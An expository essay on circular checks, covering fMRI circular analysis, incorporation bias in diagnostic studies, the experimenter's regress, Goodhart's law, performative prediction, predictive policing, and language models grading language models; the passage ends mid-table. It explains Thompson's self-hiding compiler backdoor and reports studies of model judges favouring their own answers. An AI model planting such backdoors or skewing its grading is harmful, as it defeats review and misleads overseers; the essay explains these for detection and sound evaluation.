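Even with a single source of evidence, a check isn't independent if researchers use the same data to select results and to measure them. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a set of shares that had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days. The psychologists had compared the temperature with 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange, kept the ones that matched it best, and averaged their correlations. Some were bound to match by chance, so the high average gave no reason to expect these shares to keep tracking the temperature.

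Critics have objected to a common procedure in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. A researcher might correlate each voxel's activity with people's scores on an anxiety questionnaire, select the voxels with the highest correlations, and report how strongly those voxels correlate with anxiety in the same data. The noise that helped a voxel get selected then counts again as evidence of a strong effect.

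Picking the best of many variables can produce a strong correlation even from pure noise. Suppose that 20 people fill in the questionnaire and a computer generates 10,000 random numbers for each of them in place of brain measurements. About 95% of these variables will have correlations with anxiety between −0.44 and 0.44, but the highest correlation can be expected to be a little over 0.7. If the researcher then generates new numbers for 20 new people and tests that same variable again, its correlation with anxiety will on average be zero.

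Vul and colleagues became suspicious because published correlations were higher than the reliability of the measures should have allowed. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them. If a personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and a voxel measurement 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce an average correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), which they give as 0.74. One study had reported 0.96. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had obtained their figures. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had chosen voxels because they correlated with the behavioural measure and then reported the correlation from the same data.

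The article drew several replies. According to Vul and colleagues' *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), even the defenders of existing practice granted that this method inflates correlations, but they disputed how much that mattered. Matthew Lieberman and his co-authors said that the correlations only described voxels that had already passed a proper significance test, and that nobody had taken them as estimates of effect size. In what seems a fair answer, Vul and colleagues quoted a passage in which Lieberman and others had written that brain activity predicted a trait much better than a questionnaire did, "accounting for nearly five times the variance".

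Lieberman's group also objected that the simulation in the original article used only ten people, and that noise would rarely produce a correlation of 0.8 in studies of 18 people, the average size. Vul and colleagues accepted the statistical point but replied that the studies with correlations that high had averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. These explanations are compatible, because small samples produce more noise and selection then picks out the noise that looks like an effect.

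Nobody can work out the inflation in a particular study from its published figures. At the time of the reply, Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, in which Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford found that a correlation of about 0.81 dropped to about 0.56 when they used separate data. The relationship was real, but it explained about 31% of the variation between people instead of 66%.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that used the same data to select and test an effect in a way that could distort the result. Another 20 gave too little information to tell. The researchers did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the faulty analysis and the distortion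 might be small.

They also showed how easily a careful researcher can make this mistake. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis then went as follows:

1. Using all the scanning runs, select the voxels that responded differently between any two conditions.
2. Use the odd-numbered runs to learn which pattern of activity goes with which condition.
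3. Use the even-numbered runs to test whether those patterns identify the condition.

Step 1 used the test runs to select voxels, so steps 2 and 3 did not test the method on fresh data, though they appear to. The method identified both the kind of object and the person's task more than 90% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. It did equally well when Kriegeskorte and colleagues replaced the brain data with random numbers, because step 1 had picked out voxels whose noise happened to match in the odd and even runs. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that effect had been spurious. The effect for the kind of object was real, since accuracy fell only to about 75% and remained statistically significant.

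The usual remedy is to choose voxels with one half of the data and measure the effect with the other half, or to choose them by anatomy before looking at the behavioural scores. Researchers can make the same mistake when they divide their subjects into groups. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a group of neurons that shows no overall change after a treatment. If the researchers split the neurons by how active they were beforehand, the quiet ones will appear to have become more active. Some of them were quiet only by chance in the first measurement, so they would have moved back towards the average without any treatment.

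### When the test is part of the answer key

Researchers measure a medical test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the verdict they treat as correct. Incorporation bias occurs when the test's own result helps determine that verdict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans used to detect faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was whether doctors decided to operate on the shunt. Doctors commonly look at the scans before deciding, so a scan that wrongly suggests a fault can lead to an operation and then be counted as correct.

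In the extreme case, a check is nearly circular by definition. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticizes research on how well police officers can tell when someone is impaired by drugs. In all three studies it reviews, the officers' sobriety test served as both the test for impairment and the reference standard.

Incorporation can also favour the old test over the new one. Doctors have tried measuring a substance called procalcitonin to detect blood infections in newborns, and studies often compare it with an established test, such as one for C-reactive protein. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* found that in 10 of 18 studies, the established test was also part of the reference standard. This gives the established test an advantage, so procalcitonin could lose the comparison even if it were better.

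A test need not be part of the reference standard to benefit from it. It is enough for the two to make the same mistakes, as *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows with a constructed example. The reference test in the example detects only half of the people who have the disease, though it never wrongly calls a healthy person ill. The new test detects 80% of people with the disease. For 1,000 patients, the figures work out like this:

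| | Reference test positive | Reference test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| New test positive, errors independent | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| New test positive, errors correlated at 0.4 | 480 | 320 | 800 |

Researchers who rely on the reference test know of only the 500 patients it detects. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 400 of them, and researchers correctly estimate its sensitivity at 80%. If the errors are correlated, it finds 480 and appears to be 96% sensitive, although it still misses one in five of all patients.

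The reference test's own mistakes can also make a new test look worse than it is, because researchers record a false alarm when the new test correctly identifies a patient whom the reference test missed. An inaccurate reference test tends to have this effect on a good test when its errors are independent of the new test's, but it can hide any errors that the two tests share.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* applies this distinction to software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. Researchers test many of these programs by comparing their readings of an X-ray with what experts marked on the same X-ray. This is reasonable if the researchers claim only that the program finds the dark patches an expert would find. But if they claim that it detects the disease, the test can't reveal inflammation that doesn't show on the X-ray,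 because the program and the experts will both miss it. A three-dimensional scan read by someone who has not seen the X-ray would be an independent standard, though it too misses about one case in ten when compared with tissue samples.

Removing a test from the reference standard used to judge it can make that standard less accurate. No single test settles whether a patient has Crohn's disease of the small bowel, so a panel of doctors may have to decide from all the evidence. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a trial comparing two kinds of scan, describes this problem. If the panel sees the scans, the scans may look more accurate than they are, and if it doesn't, it may misdiagnose some patients. The panel could record an opinion without the scans and then another with them, but the researchers judged this impractical for so large a trial.

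Circularity needs to be dealt with before a study is run. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of traditional Chinese tongue diagnosis for stroke patients, found that the reference diagnoses included, or may have included, the appearance of the tongue. It concluded that "no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the missing independence." Pooling more studies with the same fault gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

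### The experimenter's regress

Doctors can sometimes take a tissue sample to learn what a test should have found. Scientists looking for something nobody has ever detected have no such standard. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravity waves with large aluminium bars, and other physicists built detectors and found nothing. In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins argued that such disputes lead to what he called the experimenter's regress:

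1. To find out whether detectable gravity waves reach the Earth, we need a good detector.
2. To find out whether a detector is good, we see whether it gives the right result.
3. To know the right result, we must already know whether detectable gravity waves reach the Earth.

Weber and his critics could each say that the other side had built bad detectors. According to Perovic's (2017) summary in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins held that only an agreement from outside the experiments breaks the circle. Nautilus reports that nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim by about 1975.

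Collins also studied physicists struggling to copy a new kind of laser. They faced no such regress, because everyone knew what a working laser does. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, thinks this case doesn't support Collins's general doubts about experiments, since anybody could see whether the copy worked.

Franklin's main reply is that physicists can calibrate a detector with a substitute signal they produce themselves. In the gravity-wave dispute, they gave the detectors' bars small electrical pushes of known energy and checked whether the detectors registered them. A detector that misses a push of a certain strength is bad at detecting such pushes whether or not gravity waves exist, so physicists can use this test, which can go against either side, before they settle that question.

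Collins answered that calibration itself assumes that a gravity wave would affect the bar in much the same way as an electrical push. In notes on Cardiff University's website, he writes that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this assumption. Other groups had calibrated their detectors with rotating dumb-bells, whose gravity pulls on the bar, but Weber could have rejected that too, because the pull of a nearby weight is not a wave.

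Calibration replaces the circular question with one about how a metal bar responds to different kinds of force, which physicists have evidence about from elsewhere. Collins is right that this cannot force a determined opponent to give in, but each time Weber rejected a substitute signal, he would have had to suppose that gravity waves were less like any known force. Franklin adds that the case is unusual, and that in most experiments the substitute signal is much less open to dispute. Collins's regress remains a serious problem where physicists know very little about what they are looking for.

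### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Calibration works because a detector can't behave well only during the test, but software can be written to do that. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs and hardly anyone reads. The compiler has source code too, and programmers commonly use an existing copy of the compiler to translate it.

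In a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how an attacker could use a compiler to hide a backdoor in the program that checks passwords. The attacker makes two changes to the compiler. The first makes it insert the backdoor whenever it compiles that program, and the second makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles the compiler's own source code. The attacker can then delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who reads the source code will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler will produce another altered compiler.

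Recompiling a compiler with itself doesn't show whether it has been altered. Altered and unaltered compilers will both normally produce exact copies of themselves from the compiler's source code, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed bringing in a different compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of translating its own source code with itself. The check then has three steps:

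1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the different compiler. The result is a new program, the intermediate compiler.
2. Translate the same source code again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The check needs two compilations because two compilers usually turn the same source code into different machine code, so the intermediate compiler will not match the suspect one even if neither has been tampered with. But both come from the same source code, so they should behave the same way. When the intermediate compiler compiles that source code, it should produce exactly what an untampered copy of the suspect compiler would produce.

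How much the check relies on the different compiler depends on the result. If the two programs match, the check relies only on the different compiler not containing the same hidden alteration, or one that would reproduce it. Any other mistake or sabotage that affected the check would cause a mismatch. If the programs do not match, this is evidence against the suspect compiler only if the different compiler translated this source code correctly. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into everything it produces.

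The different compiler does not have to be trustworthy in general. It can be slow, produce inefficient machine code, and fail on many other programs. It could even contain its own backdoor, provided the backdoor doesn't affect the translation of this source code. Like Ivy in the factory, it can be worse than the thing it checks, so long as it doesn't have the same fault. This makes the attacker's job much harder, because he must tamper in advance with every compiler a suspicious programmer might choose. The programmer still has to trust the computer that runs the translations and the comparison, or repeat them on another one.

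A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, not that the source code is harmless. If the source code itself contains a backdoor, any uncompromised compiler will reproduce it and the programs will match, so somebody still has to read the source code.

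## Measures that change what they measure

Wheeler's check compares two programs without changing either. Measures of people can change what they measure, because people act on the results. Under Goodhart's law, these actions widen the gap between a measure and its target, whereas in feedback circularity they move the target towards the measure. The measure can then look more accurate the more people rely on it.

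### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in Britain, but his law applies far more widely. The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish are:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing good luck. If luck causes half of the variation in reading scores, pupils who score 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in reading.
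- Extremal: a proxy that works in the ordinary range fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in a gale stronger than its makers planned for, so its readings stop tracking the damage.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Someone who puts up windmills wherever a model predicts strong wind may build so many that the wind slows down.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

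In all four, the true goal stays fixed. The officials wanted fewer live cobras both before and after they offered the reward, so counting live cobras could show them that the scheme had failed.

### When pursuing a proxy ends in harm

A proxy can be imperfect and still do more good than harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) asks when an imperfect proxy is certain to do harm. In its main example, a website that recommends content produces four goods: advertising revenue, good-quality engagement, variety and community well-being. The site's true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and variety are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers have the system maximize only revenue and quality.

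Say that the site starts with some attention to spare and that no good can fall below zero. With starting figures of my choosing, the model gives:

| | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Spare attention used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If variety were still above zero, the system could cut it and use the freed attention to increase revenue.

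That need not be a disaster, so they add a condition. For any level of true value, the states that reach it and that the available resources allow must form a compact set when the lower limits are ignored. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep cutting one good forever and make up for it with the others. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy will push true value below any given level, as long as an omitted good can fall far enough. Without the condition, this outcome isn't guaranteed.

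The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted goods may be unable to fall very far. If the website had started with 3 of everything, its true value would have risen from 12 to 14.1, even though variety and well-being vanished. It is too strong because it never holds when there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm in that case.

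Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some good the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that reduces this good to its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then leave us worse off than we started. The website in the table meets this condition because its true value started at 18 and can't exceed about 17.3 without any variety.

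This seems to me a better account of the harm, though it describes only where the process ends, not how long the proxy will help first. Neth considers stopping when things start to get worse, but admits that this can be hard to notice. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. Stopping in time requires information about the true goal that doesn't come from the proxy, such as a survey of the website's users. When the target itself changes, even an accurate survey of the outcome may not reveal a problem.

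### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, gives two modern examples. A website that predicts you will like a video shows it to you prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. Predictions that influence their own outcomes are called performative. A 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, also titled *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning.

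A pub landlord might put up a sign each week saying how many people he expects at his quiz night. Ten regulars come whatever the sign says. For every two people on the sign, one more person comes, because a busy evening sounds like fun:

$$\text{attendance} = 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{forecast}$$

He starts by forecasting 10, and 15 people come. The next week he forecasts 15, and attendance averages 17.5. Each week he forecasts the previous week's attendance, which halves the gap between his forecast and 20. Once he forecasts 20, 20 people come, and he has no reason to change the sign again.

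His forecast is now exactly right, but it drew half of the 20 people itself. A visitor who counted the people in the room would find that the sign was correct. If he concluded that 20 people would have come without the sign, he would be wrong by ten, and counting more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake because there really are 20 people in the room.

The landlord can find out by changing the sign. If he tosses a coin each week and writes 10 instead of 20 when it lands heads, he will get about 15 people in those weeks and 20 in the others. Lowering the number on the sign by ten lowers attendance by five, so without the sign's effect he would get only his ten regulars.

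In the extreme case, attendance equals the forecast, so any forecast is right, whether it is 3 or 300. A landlord who knows his customers well and one who picks numbers at random will both have perfect records, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and accuracy is no evidence of what either knows.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can come true, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Morgenstern had worried that this was impossible. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100, the two are equal along the diagonal. The line of outcomes starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

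Refitting won't necessarily find such a forecast, even if one exists. If the landlord's customers hated crowds, attendance might be 60 minus twice the forecast. A forecast of 20 would be right, but if the landlord started at 19 and used each night's attendance as the next forecast, the forecasts would go to 22, 16 and 28, each further from 20. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and the forecast's influence is weak enough. For the landlord, weak enough means that raising the forecast on the sign by one person changes attendance by less than one.

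### A stable forecast may not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it gives rise to any better. They call it performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when we judge every model on the data that *it* would give rise to. If $D(\theta)$ stands for the data that come about when model $\theta$ is in use, then

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{error}\big(\theta,\, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big) \qquad\quad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{error}\big(\theta,\, D(\theta)\big)$$

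The landlord's forecast of 20 is both stable and best, because its error is zero. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable forecast and the best forecast can differ. Their mathematics also applies to a school that tells pupils their chances of passing an exam. The school has a strong class and a weak class of equal size. If it told everyone "50%", 70% of the strong class and 30% of the weak class would pass. Each five-point change in a class's forecast moves its pass rate one point in the same direction, because the forecast encourages or discourages pupils. The school must place the two forecasts equally far from 50%.

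| | Strong class: forecast | Strong class: passes | Weak class: forecast | Weak class: passes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Best | 83.3% | 76.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The "best" forecasts are best only at predicting each pupil's result, and they are wrong about both pass rates. Their error is still smaller because they push the classes further apart, which makes each result easier to guess. The school improves its predictions partly by discouraging the weak class until more of its pupils fail.

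Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and think "echo chamber" is a good name for a stable point. Data collected while a stable model is in use will never count against it, but provide little evidence about how other models would have done. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

A forecast that matches the outcome it produces can even be the worst one available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that such forecasts can always be found, however they influence outcomes, but that they may explain none of the differences between people. Imagine that pupils always pass at the rate their school forecasts for them. If the school forecasts 50% for everyone, half of them will pass and the forecast will be correct on average, but it won't help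 anybody guess who will pass. If the school had forecast 100% for everyone, it would have been right about every pupil. Perdomo adds that someone who saw only the results might think the forecasts were just very good and had no influence.

The argument for stable forecasts also fails when people act on a cut-off. Suppose each patient in a group has a 60% risk of an illness without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose forecast risk is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 20%, while any forecast of 50% or below leaves the risk at 60%, so no forecast can match the risk that results.

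Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumption that influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice", partly because of cut-offs like this one. They instead choose at random between several models. For 100 of these patients, a computer could pick 25 at random to receive a forecast of 51% and give the rest 50%. The doctors treat the 25, of whom 5 fall ill, and leave the other 75 untreated, of whom 45 fall ill. In total, 50 fall ill, and no single forecast would fit these results noticeably better. Such a mixture always exists under mild conditions, and their main result is a method that finds one after trying out far fewer models than earlier methods.

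The same patients show that stability is a weak requirement. If the doctors had treated all 100, only 20 would have fallen ill.

### Patrols and crime records

A forecast can also change the records used to judge it without changing the events it predicts. PredPol, a program that several American police forces have used, treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks nearby. It predicts where crime is likely, the police send officers there, and the crimes they discover go into the data for the next prediction. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an explanation of why the comparison misleads: seismographs are everywhere, so they record earthquakes wherever they happen, but police officers mostly record what they find where they have gone.

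Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this loop with a simple model of one officer and two areas:

1. An urn contains a red ball for every crime on record in area A and a black ball for every crime on record in area B.
2. Each morning somebody draws a ball, and the officer patrols the area it stands for.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovered a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

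Even when both areas have the same crime rate, the share of each colour in the urn settles at a value set by chance, which need not be half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of patrols from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

Unequal discovery rates make things worse. If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, he will in the long run spend all his time in B. While the balls are evenly split, B gains 11 of every 21 new ones. B then has more than half of the balls, so it receives more than half of the visits and gains more than 11 of every 21 new balls.

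At that point all the newly discovered crimes are in B, as the urn predicts. Anyone who checks its predictions against the arrest records will find them correct, although nearly half of the crime is in A. In this model the crime rates stay constant, and the patrols change only which crimes are recorded.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by throwing away some of the records. The more often the police visit an area, the more of its discovered crimes they leave out of the data. If officers go to A on 90% of days, they drop 90% of the crimes they discover there, and they drop only 10% of those they discover in B. Over 1,000 days this gives:

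| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days on patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered per visit | 10% | 11% |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9.9 |

The records kept are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the crime rates. The correction requires only the crime data the police already have and a record of how likely they were to visit each area.

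Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is. These reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it. If reported crimes count as much as discovered ones, the formula in the paper gives A about 46% of patrols in this example, although its share of crime is about 48%. The error is small because the two crime rates are close, and Ensign and colleagues point out that predictions are most useful to the police when the rates are far apart.

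They also ran simulations with figures for drug use in Oakland, California. In a comparison of two neighbourhoods, one that should have received 56.7% of the patrols received all of them when the urn used only discovered crimes. With the correction, its share settled near 56.7%. When they ran PredPol's model in the same way, its predictions varied widely between runs. The correction brought them close to the true rate, though they were still noisy.

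All this assumes that the crimes officers discover and the crimes residents report are both proportional to the number that occur. The second assumption is doubtful, because people in some areas are less willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues accept that their correction might not work without these assumptions. It removes the effect of where the police went, but not the effect of what they notice when they get there. Removing that would require another source of data, such as the public health surveys behind the Oakland figures.

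### The evaluation trap

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Goodhart's law predicts that developers who aim at a benchmark will raise the score faster than the ability it was meant to measure. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Theodore Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that benchmarks cause a worse problem by gradually changing what researchers mean by the ability, which Goodhart's law assumes is stable. In his account, researchers treat a good score as evidence of the ability, build systems to get good scores, and eventually come to understand the ability as whatever those systems do. The field would then have adopted operationalism, the view that a concept is defined by how it is measured, without anyone having argued for it.

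Kalaitzidis offers a four-step audit to catch this and applies it to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own.

| Step | In the worked case |
|---|---|
| 1. State the ability that the researchers claim. | "Autonomous learning", which means learning from the real world without people managing the training. |
| 2. Find the theories of learning behind the claim. | One is cybernetics, the study of systems that steer by feedback. |
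| 3. Work out what those theories require. | The system must correct its errors in real time as its surroundings respond. |
| 4. Ask whether the proposed tests can tell this ability from a substitute. | The tests count the trials needed to learn a new task and the hours of exposure needed to learn a language, and compare them with human figures. Neither looks at feedback. |

A system might need few trials because of its earlier training, even if it doesn't correct itself in real time. Kalaitzidis therefore suggests interrupting the feedback to see whether learning suffers. This is a good test because the result could go either way. Learning should get worse if the system relies on the feedback and otherwise continue as before.

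The larger claim, that researchers have come to define learning by their benchmarks, is harder to accept. Researchers can still discover that a high-scoring system has failed to learn, by writing a new benchmark or giving the system an untested task and watching it fail. If they defined learning by their benchmarks, no result could show them this. Kalaitzidis relies on this possibility himself when he recommends testing outside the original test conditions, where he says a system with the ability will perform differently from one that merely resembles it. If such tests can reveal a difference, the benchmark is a proxy for a target that still exists apart from it, which is what Goodhart's law describes.

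Neth's account of changing benchmarks also counts against the trap. When a machine passes a test of intelligence and sceptics say that this isn't what they meant by intelligence, people accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks that moving them is often reasonable, because a benchmark is only a proxy and the machine's success may have exposed what the proxy left out. Sceptics who can do this haven't let the benchmark define intelligence for them. (They could also abuse the privilege. Someone who rejects every test as soon as a machine passes it has made his own view impossible to refute.)

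Kalaitzidis could answer that new benchmarks tend to inherit the assumptions of the old ones, and that engineers respond to each failure with more data or longer training instead of asking whether their idea of learning is wrong. That may be true, but it would show only that the gap is easy to overlook, not that it has closed.

The audit's second step has its own difficulty because the result depends on which theories the auditor picks. Kalaitzidis judges the work of Dupoux and his co-authors against several traditions besides cybernetics, and he concedes that some of these deny that competence is something a system can carry from one setting to another. No test could satisfy such a theory, so we learn little about a test when it fails to do so. He regards disagreement over the choice of theories as a finding, but the auditor can still settle by definition what the ability requires.

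The paper's only evidence is a conceptual audit of one proposal. Kalaitzidis didn't run any systems or trace how researchers' use of a word such as "learning" or "reasoning" changed after a benchmark for it became popular. He says his argument would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests derived from his audit. Somebody could make that comparison by giving the same systems both kinds of test and then tasks that neither kind covered.

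## Language models that grade language models

A benchmark needs a way to grade answers. When each question has one short correct answer, a simple program can do it. Summaries and advice have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from huge amounts of existing text. They call this model a judge and use its verdicts to rank other models and sometimes to train them.

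### How a model judge works

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, describe a common procedure:

1. Two models answer the same question.
2. The judge receives a prompt containing the question, both answers without their authors' names, and an instruction to compare them impartially.
3. It picks the better answer or declares a tie.
4. It compares them again with the answers in the opposite order. If it picks one answer the first time and the other the second time, the result is a tie.

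The fourth step is needed because the order of the answers affects the verdict. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. The verdicts on hundreds of questions give each model a win rate, which determines its rank.

A judge can also score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can average the possible scores, weighted by probability. If the judge assigns 60% to "4" and 40% to "5", the answer gets 4.4.

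When a language model grades other models, the resulting ranking can agree well with people's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.967 between a ranking based on human votes and the one from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions whose answers are graded by a model. But a ranking can be right overall and still misplace a few models, and the main concern is models connected to the judge. The judge may be grading its own answers or those of a model from the same company. The graded model may have been trained on the judge's output. Sometimes the judge has also supplied the reference answers.

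### When the judge writes the answer key

A language model graded against its own answers gets full marks, but the effect of using those answers to grade other models is less obvious. Suppose a judge model correctly answers 80 of 100 four-choice questions, and a researcher uses its answers to mark two other models.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and the judge are right | 55 | 75 |
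| Only the judge is right | 25 | 5 |
| Only the other model is right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score by the judge's key | 64 | 78 |

The stronger model is the best of the three, but it ranks second to the judge, which scores 100. The stronger model loses 15 marks for being right where the judge is wrong. The weaker model loses only 5 marks that way and gains 9 for repeating the judge's mistakes. If the weaker model had chosen at random among the wrong answers, it would have gained about 5 marks, and its score would have been correct.

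In the table, two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this average rate among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). When they used the best model from each company as a judge in this way, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers advise checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers.

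### Favouring itself or being right

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score its own output higher than equally good output from others. It is hard to measure because it requires knowing which outputs are equally good. If a strong model prefers its own answer nine times out of ten, it may be biased, or its answers may have been better in those cases.

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and compare the summaries. They found evidence of bias without needing to know which summaries were better. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, they can't both be right, because the chances add up to more than 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of judges. As with Regnault's mercury thermometers, this shows that something is wrong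 but not which instrument is at fault.

The researchers suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognized them. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They acknowledged that this correlation could not prove that recognition caused the preference.

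Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where researchers can check answers without a judge. They looked at cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. On mathematics, two of the largest judges were right more than 95% of the time when they chose their own answers. But one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, still chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong.

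These two figures are compatible. If a judge always voted for itself without reading anything and solved 96 of 100 such problems, 96% of its votes for itself would be justified, but it would also vote for itself on the four problems it got wrong. A high share of justified votes therefore shows that a model is good at mathematics, but doesn't show that it is comparing the answers.

### A control group of wrong answers

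The 86% figure looks damning, but it has an innocent explanation. Someone who gets a sum wrong is also likely to be taken in by a classmate's wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control group. For each question on which the judge's answer had lost to a better one, they found another model whose answer had also lost to it. They then asked the judge to compare each losing answer with the better one, and took the difference:

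$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own losing answer}) - P(\text{judge picks the other model's losing answer})$$

Both probabilities are for the same question, with the same better answer as the alternative. If the judge errs only because the question is hard for it, it should do about equally badly both times, and the difference should average zero.

They applied this to 16 models and nine sets of tasks, repeating the experiments of four earlier papers. Some of their results were:

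| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65% | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62% | +19 points |
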